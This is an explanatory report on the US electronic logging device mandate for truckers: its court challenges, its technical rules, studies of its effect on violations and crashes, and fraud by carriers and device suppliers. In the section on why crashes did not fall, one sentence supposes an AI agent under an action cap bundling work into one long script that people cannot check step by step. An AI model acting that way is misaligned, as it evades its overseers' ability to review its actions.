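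OOIDA sued, and in August 2011 the Chicago court struck down the rule before any carrier had to comply. The law required FMCSA to ensure that carriers would not use monitoring devices to harass drivers. The agency had written only one sentence about this, stating that it had taken the requirement into account.

In 2012, Congress ordered FMCSA to require ELDs in most commercial vehicles. The agency issued the final rule in December 2015 and estimated that it would cost about $1.8 billion a year and bring about $3 billion a year in benefits, four-fifths of them from reduced paperwork (FMCSA, 2015). Carriers had to comply from 18 December 2017, but those with an older type of recorder could keep it until the rule took full effect on 16 December 2019 (Holland & Knight, 2017).

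OOIDA also challenged this rule, but in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (Hamilton, 2016), the Chicago court rejected all five of its arguments, including the claim that the devices violate drivers' privacy. Holland & Knight reported that in June 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The court put the number of drivers affected at 3.5 million. Short-haul drivers, who must stay within 150 air miles of their base (about 173 ordinary miles), need no standard log and therefore no ELD. Drivers may log on paper if they rarely need a log, are delivering the vehicle they are driving, or have a truck older than model year 2000. Drivers exempt only from the device must still obey the limits on hours.

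### What the device measures

The technical appendix to FMCSA's hours rules requires an ELD to connect to the engine's electronic control module, the computer that manages the engine. The device reads from this module whether the engine has power, whether the truck is moving, how far it has travelled and how many hours the engine has run. The ELD must be working within a minute of the engine receiving power. It also determines the time and the truck's position, and it must not let the driver or the carrier alter them.

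The device switches the driver's status to driving once the truck exceeds a set speed, which may not be higher than 5 miles per hour. After the truck has stood still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver to confirm that they are still driving. If the driver does not respond within a minute, it changes the status to on duty but not driving. Driving time therefore continues through red lights and short traffic jams. But a truck that creeps forward at 4 miles per hour in a queue for a loading dock may never trigger the switch to driving.

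The appendix forbids any other automatic change of status. A driver who parks without touching the screen keeps accumulating duty time and gets no credit for rest, even while asleep in the berth. Forgetting an entry therefore reduces the hours the driver can work, which gives drivers a reason to keep the log up to date.

Each change of status creates an event record. It contains:

- a sequence number, the date and the time
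- the miles driven and the hours run since the engine last started
- the truck's position, accurate to about a mile, which the device displays as a distance from a nearby town
- any note from the driver
- codes that show whether the entry came from the device or a person, and whether a later edit has replaced it
- warnings about any fault in the device or its data

The device makes separate records when a driver logs in or out, when the engine starts or stops, and when the driver certifies the day's log. If the truck is moving and an hour has passed without a change of status, the device also records the time, position, mileage and engine hours. A driver who sets off at 7:00 and drives until noon leaves hourly records at 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00. On every long drive, these records give inspectors evidence that they had to look for in toll receipts when logs were on paper.

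At a roadside inspection, the driver starts the data transfer with a single step. The file covers the current day and the previous seven. The device must be able to send it either over the internet, by web service and email, or directly, by USB and Bluetooth. It must also be able to show the log on a screen or print it, in case the connection fails.

### When nobody logs in, or the device fails

If the truck moves while nobody is logged in, the device displays a warning and records the driving under an account called "Unidentified Driver". The next driver to log in must either accept that time or state that it belongs to someone else. The carrier then has to assign it to the right driver or explain in a note why it remains unassigned. Inspectors receive a separate report of unidentified driving. If unidentified driving exceeds 30 minutes in a day, the device also turns on a warning for every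 driver who uses it that day or in the next seven days.

A driver who logs out to gain an extra hour can hide who was driving, but the device still records that the truck moved. Using a colleague's login is harder to detect, because the device identifies the account, not the person using it. Carriers must match each account to a valid driving licence, and the device must refuse a second account for the same licence at the same carrier. Neither requirement stops drivers from sharing login details.

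The device also has to detect its own failures. It records each one by its one-character code and keeps a light on in the cab while the failure lasts.

| Malfunction | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Power | The device has missed at least 30 minutes of driving in 24 hours |
| Engine connection | The device has lost engine data for more than 30 minutes in 24 hours |
| Clock | The time is more than 10 minutes off |
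| Position | The device has had no valid position for more than 60 minutes of travel in 24 hours |
| Storage | The device can no longer save or retrieve required records |
| Data transfer | Several checks in a row have failed to confirm that the transfer system works |

A driver might unplug the device to avoid all this. *Technical FAQ's*, an online copy of the agency's guidance, explains that when the driver reconnects it, the device must report any jump in the odometer reading as a malfunction. The missing miles show that the truck moved while the device was disconnected, but not who drove it or when.

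When the device malfunctions, the driver must notify the carrier in writing within 24 hours, reconstruct any missing logs for that day and the previous seven, and keep paper logs until the device works again. The carrier has eight days to repair it, though it can request more time. Trucks must therefore carry enough blank log pages for eight days. The requirement to carry the device's manual ended in July 2026, according to CCJ's *DOT rolls back redundant regulations for truck drivers* (2026). Until the device is repaired, inspectors rely on the driver's own account and receipts, as they did before 2017.

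### Who may change an entry

Drivers may correct their own logs but must explain each change in a note of at least four characters. The carrier's office staff may propose corrections after the driver submits the log, but these take effect only if the driver accepts them. The driver must then certify the day's log again.

An electronic logging device keeps the original entry when someone edits a log. Suppose a driver goes to bed at 20:00 but forgets to change status until 22:00, so the log shows two extra hours on duty. When the driver corrects this, the device marks the old entry as changed and adds a new one, with a code showing that the driver made it. The device also keeps any change that the carrier proposes and the driver rejects. Inspectors receive every version. In 2015 FMCSA presented this as a protection for drivers, since a carrier cannot secretly rewrite their logs.

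Nobody may edit the hourly records or those of logins, engine starts and malfunctions, or shorten automatically recorded driving time. The device has measured that the truck moved, so the only uncertainty is who drove it and for what purpose. The ban on shortening driving time has two exceptions, both about who drove. Drivers can accept unidentified driving as their own, and two co-drivers can reassign hours that the device assigned to the wrong one, if both confirm the change and each is listed as co-driver in the other's log.

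Drivers must declare the purpose before they set off. They can select personal use, which counts as off-duty time, or a "yard move", such as shifting the truck around a depot, which counts as on-duty time but not as driving. A driver who forgets can explain the mistake in a note but cannot change the recorded driving to rest.

The edit history is useful only when the first entry was accurate. If a driver selects "off duty" on arriving at a warehouse and then spends three hours loading, the log is false even though nobody edited it.

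### Check values and deliberate forgery

Each record of a change in status carries a two-character check value. The device calculates it from ten of the record's fields, including the date, time, mileage, position and username. It converts every character in those fields to a number, adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. It then writes the remainder as eight binary digits, rotates them three places to the left and flips the first two and last two.

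If the characters add up to 300, for example, the remainder is 44, or 00101100 in binary. Rotating gives 01100001, and flipping gives 10100010, which the device stores in hexadecimal as A2. A computer that receives the record can repeat the calculation, and a different result shows that the record has changed. There are only 256 possible values, so roughly one randomly corrupted record in 256 would pass by chance. Similar values cover each line of the file and the whole file.

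According to the appendix, the check value is meant to identify records that may have been "inappropriately modified". But the appendix also publishes the formula, which uses no secret key, so anyone who changes a record can compute a new check value to match. Some changes, such as replacing 13:00 with 10:30, don't alter the check value at all, because it is based on the sum of the characters regardless of their order.

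The file also includes a stronger safeguard, an authentication value that depends on a private key. In the appendix's example, the device combines selected contents of the file and signs them with the key. FMCSA has the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. Anyone without the private key who altered a signed field in the finished file would be caught. But the device's maker chooses which fields to include, and a signature created at export also covers any false entries already in the device's memory. The signature is therefore good evidence of where the file came from, but much weaker evidence that its contents are true.

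Against an ordinary driver, an ELD's log is both tamper-resistant (hard to alter) and tamper-evident (alterations show afterwards). The driver cannot shorten driving time or change the clock. Alterations show because the original records are preserved and because sequence numbers run continuously across everyone who uses the device, so a gap points to a deleted record.

Neither property holds against someone who controls the device's software, because that person could delete a record, renumber the rest and recalculate every check value. The law forbids drivers and carriers to reprogram or jam an ELD, but the ban does not make changes visible. The carrier must keep a backup on a separate device, which helps only if the carrier is not involved in the fraud. Makers certify their own devices. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that FMCSA revoked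 133 of them in November 2026, the most at one time. *FMCSA's Barrs* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) had reported in October that the agency was considering changes to its oversight of the devices.

### One day on the device

The table follows a driver who starts at 6:00 after a full rest and spends three hours at a warehouse, waiting and helping to load. An entry counts as measured if it comes from the engine or the device's own clock and position, and as declared if the driver selects it.

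| Time | What happens | What the log shows | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | Driver logs in and starts the engine | Login, engine start | Engine start measured, identity declared |
| 6:00–6:30 | Inspects the truck | On duty, not driving | Declared |
| 6:30–10:00 | Drives | Driving, with records at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 | Measured |
| 10:00–13:00 | Waits and helps to load | Off duty | Declared (falsely) |
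| 13:00–17:00 | Drives | Driving, with records at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00 | Measured |
| 17:00–17:20 | Drives to a restaurant | Off duty, personal use | Movement measured, purpose declared |
| 17:20–18:30 | Eats | Off duty | Declared |
| 18:30 onwards | Rests in the truck | Sleeper berth | Declared |

The log shows the correct 7.5 hours of driving, but only 8 of the 11 hours the driver worked, so three hours are missing from the count toward the 60- or 70-hour cap. The false entry does not extend the 14-hour window.

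The log shows the truck near the warehouse from 10:00 to 13:00, which might prompt an inspector to ask what the driver was doing. The location alone doesn't prove that the driver was working, because the carrier could have released the driver to sleep while others loaded the truck. FMCSA acknowledged in 2015 that ELDs are highly effective at monitoring driving, but that inspectors still need supporting documents to verify other work. For example, a dispatch message asking the driver to help with the load would expose the false entry.

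During the trip to the restaurant, the device records that the truck moved, but those 20 minutes don't count as driving time because the driver selected personal use. To protect privacy, the device records the position on such trips only to within about 10 miles and omits the mileage. It still stores the odometer reading whenever the engine starts or stops, so an inspector may be able to tell a 5-mile trip to dinner from 50 miles toward the next delivery. Personal use is off by default, and carriers have to enable it for each driver.

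The device is least informative about rest. It records that the truck was parked overnight, but not whether the driver slept, did paperwork in the berth or worked somewhere else. Work at a second job appears in the log only if the driver enters it.

An ELD does limit how much work a driver can hide. On a paper log, drivers could underreport their duty time as far as their receipts allowed. With a working ELD and the driver's own login, reported duty time cannot fall below the driving time that the device records. A driver with the average schedule in the Michigan survey could still work 81 hours under a 60-hour cap by logging all other work as rest, the same as on paper, but could not go beyond that by hiding driving too. The device therefore makes the cap much stricter for someone who drives nearly all day than for someone who spends half the day at loading docks.

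### Harassment and privacy

In its 2016 case, OOIDA objected both that the devices recorded too little automatically and that they exposed drivers to too much monitoring. It argued that Congress had required devices that record duty status "automatically", and that a driver who enters loading time by hand can falsify it. The court agreed that drivers could falsify these entries, but reasoned that detecting all work automatically would require something like constant video surveillance or sensors that monitor the driver's body, which Hamilton calls "breathtakingly invasive". Congress had also told the agency to consider drivers' privacy, which is partly why the devices still rely on drivers to enter some work by hand. And Congress had copied the requirement's wording from the 2010 rule, which covered recorders with similar limitations.

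The rule defines harassment narrowly. A carrier harasses a driver if it uses information from the device in a way that it knows, or should know, will lead the driver to exceed the hours limits or to drive while ill or too tired. The driver can file a complaint, and the carrier faces a penalty on top of the one for the underlying violation. Technical features also protect drivers, who can silence the device in the berth and get copies of their own records without asking the carrier.

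OOIDA objected that the definition covers only a small part of what drivers would call harassment. For example, if a dispatcher sees that a well-rested driver has three hours of driving left and phones repeatedly to demand that the driver use them, the calls are not harassment under the definition unless they lead to a violation. Overdrive's *Appeals court vacates onboard recorder reg* reported that the 2011 ruling directed the agency to explain the difference between monitoring productivity and harassing drivers. FMCSA did so by making a safety violation the test, and the court accepted that this gave officials objective criteria. The test is easy to apply, but carriers can still use the log to press drivers for every lawful hour.

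OOIDA's constitutional argument was that the mandate violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. The court did not decide whether the mandate amounts to a search. It held that trucking is so closely regulated that officials may inspect the data without a warrant, as they already could with paper logs. It also noted that the device records only at certain moments and gives an approximate location. These limits apply to the log that inspectors see, but the specifications set a minimum, and a carrier's own fleet-management system can track its trucks more closely.

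## What the mandate did to compliance, speeding and crashes

Electronic logs made it much harder to hide driving beyond the limits, and after December 2017 inspectors found far fewer drivers exceeding them. But crashes did not clearly fall, and drivers at the smallest carriers, whose habits the mandate changed most, received more citations for speeding and other unsafe driving.

### What the agency forecast

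In the 2015 rule, FMCSA forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued these gains at $572 million, less than a third of the rule's annual cost. About $790 million of that cost would come from carriers obeying limits they had been breaking, so the agency expected many drivers to lose working time. Without the paperwork savings, the costs would have exceeded the benefits by almost $1.3 billion a year.

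According to FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023), the agency ran several analyses and used its judgement to choose a conservative estimate of the crashes avoided. A saving of 26 lives a year, like the 19 that FMCSA expected from the 2011 rule, would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between years.

### Trucks with and without recorders

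The most detailed study before the mandate was *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), which Virginia Tech's transportation institute conducted for FMCSA. The researchers collected records from 11 carriers for 2008 to 2012, covering 15.6 billion miles and 82,943 crashes. Six of the carriers kept their drivers' logs on electronic recorders. The researchers compared trucks with and without recorders, adjusting for year, carrier and other safety equipment, and in most comparisons for whether the truck did long-haul or regional work. They excluded a twelfth carrier because it had given recorders mostly to new drivers, whose inexperience would have distorted the comparison.

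| Outcome per mile driven | Trucks with recorders, compared with trucks without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 12% lower | 10% to 14% lower |
| Crashes the carrier blamed on its driver | 5% lower | 2% to 8% lower |
| Crashes serious enough for federal records | 1% lower | 8% lower to 6% higher |
| Fatigue-related crashes | 1% lower | 20% lower to 22% higher |
| Violations of the limits on hours | 53% lower | 17% to 74% lower |
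| Violations in keeping the log | 49% lower | 34% to 61% lower |

The researchers concluded that recorders had a clear safety benefit, and attributed the lack of any difference in serious and fatigue-related crashes to small samples. That is a fair explanation for the fatigue-related crashes, since there were fewer than 1,000 and the researchers had to identify them from crash descriptions without knowing how long the drivers had slept or driven. It is less convincing for the serious crashes, because there were almost 9,000, the estimated effect is close to zero, and the interval excludes any reduction much larger than 8 percent.

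The reduction was also larger for all crashes than for those the carriers blamed on their drivers. This is odd, because if recorders prevent crashes by keeping tired drivers off the road, they should have the most effect on crashes that truck drivers cause. Before adjustment, three of the six carriers had more crashes per mile in trucks with recorders than in trucks without them. One large carrier, which accounted for over half of the miles driven with recorders, had a third fewer. How that carrier chose its trucks or ran its fleet could explain much of the overall result.

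OOIDA objected that the study counted every kind of crash except those the devices were supposed to prevent, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *OOIDA Refutes Recent Electronic Logging Device Study* (2014). The complaint is partly fair, because although the researchers estimated fatigue-related crashes separately, they found no difference in them.

### Fewer hours violations

Violations fell after the mandate took effect in all the counts, though by different amounts. FMCSA reported that 1.19 percent of driver inspections found a breach of the daily or weekly limits in December 2017 and 0.77 percent did four years later, a drop of about a third. Overdrive's *Some pain amidst the gains* counted 39 percent fewer violations in the first months of the mandate than in the same months a year earlier. According to Supply Chain Dive, researchers from Northeastern University and the University of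 Arkansas found violations in 6 percent of inspections before the mandate and 2.5 percent once officials enforced it strictly. Their percentages are higher than FMCSA's partly because they also counted false and missing logs.

Electronic logs make excess driving easier to spot, so citations for it should have risen if drivers had behaved as before. Citations fell, which is good evidence that drivers drove less beyond the limits. It is weaker evidence about total working hours, because drivers still enter their loading and waiting time themselves.

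### Small carriers drove less safely

The main study of the mandate's effects is *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021). It uses data on about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to 1 September 2018. This period includes almost a year before the mandate, a phase of light enforcement, and strict enforcement from 1 April 2018, when penalties for driving without a device increased.

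Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group, according to Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. They subtracted the change among the large carriers from the change among small ones, a method known as difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as bad weather or a busy year for freight. The result is the effect of the mandate only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

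The table gives the simple changes that the three researchers published in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, before any statistical adjustment.

| Measure | One truck | Two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections finding an intentional hours violation | 10.6% before, 8.0% under light and 6.0% under strict enforcement | Fell | Low throughout |
| Weekly unsafe-driving violations, 2017 to 2018 | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |
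| Weekly crashes, 2017 to 2018 | Up 11.6% | Up by a similar amount | Slightly down, not statistically significant |

Unsafe driving here includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Such violations among independent owner-operators rose from 248 a week to 356. Walton College's summary of the published article gives a smaller increase of 26 percent for single-truck carriers, probably because the article adjusts for other changes over the period. The increase was largest where the mandate had changed compliance most, as one would expect if the mandate caused it.

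The evidence on crashes is less firm. The researchers had crash counts but not the miles each small carrier drove, and a carrier that drives more will usually crash more. They allowed for this with an index of national freight shipments, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections. None of these would reveal a boom in which each owner-operator drove more miles while large fleets' mileage stayed the same. The article concludes only that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers and may have risen. In the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, Andrew Balthrop, one of the three researchers, goes further, saying that unsafe driving likely caused an increase in accidents, which is consistent with the data but not established by them.

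Some critics argued that fatigue-related crashes would be a better test of the mandate. Balthrop replied in Heavy Duty Trucking that these crashes capture only part of its effect, because a hard stop at the end of the day changes drivers' incentives. He is right about road safety, since a crash caused by speeding does just as much harm when the driver is rested, but fatigue-related crashes would be the better measure of whether shorter hours reduce fatigue.

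The increase in unsafe driving could have offset the benefit of fewer hours violations. Among single-truck carriers, hours violations fell by 43 percent and unsafe-driving violations rose by 26 percent. For a rough calculation, suppose crashes of each kind changed in the same proportions. If a share *f* of crashes came from driving beyond the limits and a share *s* from unsafe driving, total crashes would change by 0.26*s* − 0.43*f*, so they would rise if *s* were more than about 1.65 times *f*. FMCSA guessed in 2000 that fatigue played a part in 15 percent of fatal truck crashes. Even if every one of those fatigued drivers had been over the limit, unsafe driving would have to account for only about 25 percent of fatal truck crashes to cancel the benefit.

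### Later evidence

Elking (2022) made the same kind of comparison for road deaths and found that the mandate had not reduced them. This agrees with the earlier study, but deaths are too rare for such a comparison to detect the 26 a year that FMCSA had hoped to prevent. The result is therefore evidence only against a much larger reduction in deaths.

FMCSA has not claimed to have measured the mandate's effect on safety. Its 2023 report said the effect was hard to isolate because of the pandemic, the looser hours rules of 2020 and a new national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations. FreightWaves' *DOT* reported that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023, and that fatal truck crashes rose 13 percent between 2020 and 2021. Neither figure is strong evidence of the devices' effect, because traffic and policing changed greatly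 in those years.

Overdrive's *FMCSA to Congress* reported that hours violations went back up significantly after the 2020 rule changes, while crashes and deaths stayed mostly flat. So crashes did not clearly fall when compliance improved or rise when it worsened, although the pandemic complicates this comparison too.

### Why crashes did not fall

The researchers' explanation is that drivers hurried. A driver who used to drive 12 hours at 60 miles per hour, but log only 11, covered 720 miles. To cover the same distance within the 11-hour limit, that driver now has to average 65.5 miles per hour. That is 9 percent faster, and it increases the energy the brakes must absorb in a stop by 19 percent, because that energy rises with the square of the speed. Alex Scott told FreightWaves, in *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, that lost productivity meant drivers "have had to try to work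 faster". If time pressure is the cause, speeds should rise most towards the end of the 14-hour window, after long waits at docks, and among drivers paid by the mile. Researchers could check this using speed records from the trucks.

The limits may also track fatigue too loosely for better compliance to matter much. A driver can be exhausted after six legal hours at night, or fresh after 12 by day. However, IIHS's *Large trucks*, a research summary from an insurer-funded institute, notes that drivers who report breaking the hours rules are more likely to report having fallen asleep at the wheel. It also cites a study in which drivers with hours or logbook violations were more likely to have triggered their crashes. But people who break one rule may be careless about others, so fatigue may not explain the link. To separate the effects of fatigue and carelessness, researchers would need crash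 reports that record recent sleep, and drivers whose hours fell while their speed stayed the same.

The mix of small carriers may also have changed. If careful owner-operators retired rather than install a device, and newcomers replaced them, violations would rise even if no individual driver drove faster. Researchers could check this by tracking the same drivers before and after the mandate. Some carriers may also have bought trucks older than model year 2000, which are exempt, to keep using paper logs. Spot's *Effects of the ELD Mandate*, a blog post by a logistics company, lists this among the questions the study left open, along with whether the mandate put carriers out of business. FMCSA confirmed the exemption in 2026.

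Finally, random variation in crash counts is large enough to hide a benefit as small as the one FMCSA predicted. That would explain why nobody has found it, but it wouldn't explain why citations for unsafe driving rose so much more at small carriers than at large ones.

Hurrying is the explanation that best fits that difference. Criminologists call it "offence displacement" when stricter policing of one offence leads people to commit another. An accurate meter makes a limit easier to enforce but does not remove people's reasons for exceeding it. Karen Levy, who wrote a book about the devices, told Truckers News, in *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, that many drivers see low pay and long waits at docks as the industry's real problems. The mandate fixed neither problem, and it stopped drivers from coping with them by falsifying logs. Drivers could still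 make up time by going faster, because the hours rules do not limit speed. An AI agent with a strict cap on its number of actions could similarly do more with each one, for example by running one long script instead of 50 short commands that someone could check separately.

### When somebody watches the speed

CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reports an analysis that appears to contradict this. The analysis found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry from the eight months before strict enforcement to the eight months after. The analyst credited fleet-management systems, which carriers often buy with the logging device and which can report a truck's speed to the office.

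The two periods cover different seasons, August to March and April to November, whereas Alex Scott and colleagues compared the same months of two years. Still, both findings could be partly right. In a company with a safety department, somebody sees the speed data and can call the driver, while an owner-operator with one truck has no office to report to. *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (Hazarika, Marc Scott and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that such technology improves driving when managers use it for coaching, and that its effect depends heavily on how they manage it.

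Regulators could also have limited speed directly. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* reported that OOIDA's research arm welcomed the 2019 version of the Scott study but worried that safety advocates would use it to argue for compulsory speed limiters. FMCSA's *Supporting America’s Truck Drivers* (2026) announced that the government had withdrawn its proposal for limiters on heavy vehicles, arguing that trucks moving slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard.

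### The case for keeping the devices

In *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, Heller and Sanner, two officials of the Truckload Carriers Association, rejected the idea that the mandate's main goal was to reduce crashes and speeding. The 2015 rule does state that its requirements will improve compliance with the hours limits. But it also states that they will make roads safer and includes a dollar value for that benefit, so it is reasonable to judge the mandate on safety too.

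ATA has a stronger argument. According to FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*, ATA told the Transportation Department that critics blame the device for the effects of the hours rules. A device that records driving time does not stop anyone from resting. If the 14-hour window makes drivers hurry, the government should change the window, but to do that sensibly it needs to know what hours people really work. When drivers evaded a limit by falsifying their logs, regulators could not tell whether it was too strict.

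That is a good reason to keep accurate records, but the mandate changed more than record-keeping. Many drivers had treated the limits as flexible for decades, and the devices removed most of that flexibility without anyone deciding whether the limits still made sense when strictly enforced. Scott and colleagues suggest a remedy close to ATA's. They favor more flexible hours for small carriers, which often have to wait while a warehouse loads the truck, whereas large carriers can leave an empty trailer and pick up a full one.

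OOIDA does not dispute that compliance improved, but says no data show fewer crashes. It wants the mandate repealed or, failing that, an exemption for small carriers with good safety records. If the department granted such exemptions by lottery among qualifying carriers and recorded miles and speeds for both winners and losers, it could find out within a few years whether the devices make these drivers speed. Detecting an effect on crashes would take longer because there are so few of them.

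## Manipulated devices and who certifies them

The drop in hours violations after 2017 is only as reliable as the logs that inspectors read. Drivers falsified paper logs themselves, but with an electronic device the carrier or the device's supplier can do it for them. In Overdrive's *ELD tampering* (2025), Jeremy Disbrow, an inspection specialist at the roadside inspectors' alliance CVSA, said that inspectors had reported only isolated cases of completely rewritten logs until about mid-2024, but found many more over the following year. Rewritten logs therefore probably had little effect on the compliance figures from 2018, but they make current figures less trustworthy.

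### From the driver's entries to the supplier's servers

Drivers can still misuse the categories they enter themselves. They may select personal use while hauling a load, claim to be off duty while refuelling, or drive without logging in. But the device records when the truck moved, so inspectors can usually work out how much rest the driver has had, according to *CVSA Issues New Inspection Guidance on ELD Tampering, False Logs* (Lockridge, 2026).

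A carrier can also give one driver two accounts. In a case that CVSA describes to inspectors, a carrier created a second account in the same driver's name, with a capital letter changed to lower case and one digit of the licence number altered. The driver switched accounts whenever the hours on one ran out. An ELD must reject a second account with the same licence number, but the altered digit made the number look like a different licence.

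The National Transportation Safety Board found invented drivers when it investigated a 2022 collision between a truck and a bus. The truck driver was fatigued, and his log listed a co-driver of whom investigators found no trace. He told them that when his hours ran out, the carrier, Triton Logistics, wanted him to stop and phone its hours-of-service department, whose staff would log him out and log in a new driver so that he could continue. Lockridge (2025) reports in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* that FMCSA's review after the crash found this was not an isolated case. In 2024 the board recommended requiring suppliers to keep a record of every change to a carrier's driver accounts, including who made it and when.

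Suppliers can falsify logs more thoroughly than drivers or carriers can. Someone with access to a supplier's servers can change the times, positions and other data together, so that the log looks lawful and shows no sign of editing. According to Disbrow, a driver who runs out of hours typically contacts the carrier, which asks a third party, often outside the United States, to alter the log. A company called Logbook Hub advertised that it would "fix" logbooks for $30 a week. Its representative told a dispatcher that it could help someone who had used up both the 11 and the 14 hours. Even at the 1997 pay rates that Belzer and Sedo studied, a driver would earn back the fee in little more than two extra hours of driving.

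In November 2026 FMCSA accused suppliers of similar practices (Lockridge, 2026, *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform*). It alleged that some ran a support line that carriers could call to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was on the road, and that some uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Others allegedly produced logs that showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles per hour. A 650-mile trip logged at that speed uses 5 hours of the driving limit, compared with 10 hours at 65 miles per hour.

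Disbrow said in Transport Topics' *CVSA to Enforce New ELD‑Tampering Out‑of‑Service Rule April 1* that carriers sometimes force drivers to cooperate in manipulating logs, and that drivers often tell inspectors they work 19 hours a day or more. He said drivers at carriers that manipulate logs work 90 hours or more a week, which is above the 82-hour average that the restart allows. These accounts come from drivers whom inspectors have caught or questioned, so they probably describe the worst cases.

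### Catching a rewritten log

An inspector needs a document that the carrier and supplier did not produce to expose a rewritten log. In a CVSA example, a log showed a driver off duty in Tolleson, Arizona, from 21:00 on 10 August 2024, but a fuel receipt placed the driver 1,304 miles away in Strafford, Missouri, on 11 August. The log showed the same fuel stop on 8 August because someone had moved the record back by three days. Almost 21 hours of driving were missing. Inspectors used the same kind of evidence against paper logs, but some suppliers now also alter electronic shipping papers to match the false log.

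Thorough falsification also used to protect drivers from being taken off the road. To order a driver to stop because of a false log, an inspector had to prove that the driver was over a limit at that moment. Inspectors could prove this if one entry was false, but not if the supplier had invented several days, because nobody could tell when the driver had rested. Since 1 April 2026, inspectors who find such a log can order the driver off the road for 10 hours, the length of a full daily rest.

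The new rule had its first large test in May 2026, when International Roadcheck, CVSA's annual three-day inspection campaign, focused on tampering. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports 53,271 driver inspections, which produced 266 out-of-service violations for false logs (about one for every 200 drivers) and 146 for ELD tampering (about one for every 365). The true rates of falsification are probably higher, because the figures leave out drivers whom inspectors cited but allowed to continue and drivers whose false logs passed inspection. CVSA had also announced the dates and the focus in February, so dishonest carriers could plan to keep their trucks parked for those three days.

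Inspectors recorded 58,382 false-log violations in all of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*. That is 85 percent more than the 31,575 that Bray counted for most of 2015, when most drivers did not yet have to use an ELD. A device that records every movement makes some false entries easier to spot, such as a drive to a delivery logged as personal use, so the increase does not show that falsification is more common than it was on paper.

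CVSA also compared two years of crash records for carriers at the 2026 Roadcheck. Carriers cited for tampering had a 55.7 percent higher crash rate than other carriers, according to *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026). CVSA warned that this was only an association. The carriers cited for tampering also had more drivers and vehicles ordered off the road, so they may crash more because they neglect safety in general. The comparison can help inspectors decide which carriers to inspect, but it cannot show how many crashes tampering causes.

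### Self-certification and relaunched products

Since February 2016, companies that sell ELDs in the United States have certified their own products and registered them with FMCSA. The agency did not test the devices or check their software before listing them. By July 2025 its registry contained more than 1,000 models. Canada requires independent certification, and Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* has 106 entries.

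Self-certification is not unusual, since American carmakers also certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. But some carriers want a log they can alter, and a supplier that follows the specifications loses those customers to one that does not. Carmakers face little such pressure, because hardly anyone wants a car with faulty brakes.

FMCSA can remove a device from the registry if it does not meet the requirements. Under FMCSA's *ELD Registration and Certification*, the agency first notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to dispute the facts or explain how it will correct the fault. If the supplier does not reply, the agency removes the device. Carriers then have up to 60 days to replace it. In the meantime, their drivers keep their own records on paper or in logging software, as FMCSA (2025) instructed after several removals. Inspectors treat drivers who still use the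 device after the deadline as having no log and order them off the road. If the supplier fixes the fault, FMCSA restores the device to the registry.

Some suppliers have started again under another name. Zach Meiborg, who owns a trucking company and campaigns against log fraud, said that they "copy and paste their code" and open a new business the following week. Disbrow described the same pattern, and FMCSA acknowledged that its old process made it easier to re-register revoked devices. Others have returned under the same name. FMCSA removed devices from a supplier called Gorilla Fleet Safety in May 2025, and CDLLife's *FMCSA knocks 14 ELDs off list off approved devices* (2026) includes the same company in the March 2026 revocations.

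Removing one brand may also leave identical software on the market. Ben Wilkens, cybersecurity director of the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a trade group, warned in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (June 2026) that dozens of registered devices may share the same software under different brand names. If that software allows secret edits, a carrier whose device loses its registration can switch to another brand that runs it and keep making them.

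### The vetting overhaul of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of how devices reach the registry. The Transportation Department's explanation, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026), was that "bad actors" were using fraudulent devices to break the hours rules. Applications now go through these steps:

1. FMCSA verifies the supplier's contact information, the technical specifications and pictures of the device.
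2. It compares the application with its lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices.
3. It approves the application, asks for more information, refers it for further review or denies it.

The second step addresses relaunched products and should catch a supplier that reuses its old address or pictures. It is less likely to catch one that uses a new company and a redesigned screen, because the published steps do not include comparing the software. Brandon Wiseman of TruckSafe Consulting called the agency's role "procedural rather than technical". Suppliers still certify themselves, and FMCSA does not test devices in a laboratory or on the road. The new checks apply only to applications, so they did not cover devices already on the list.

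### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

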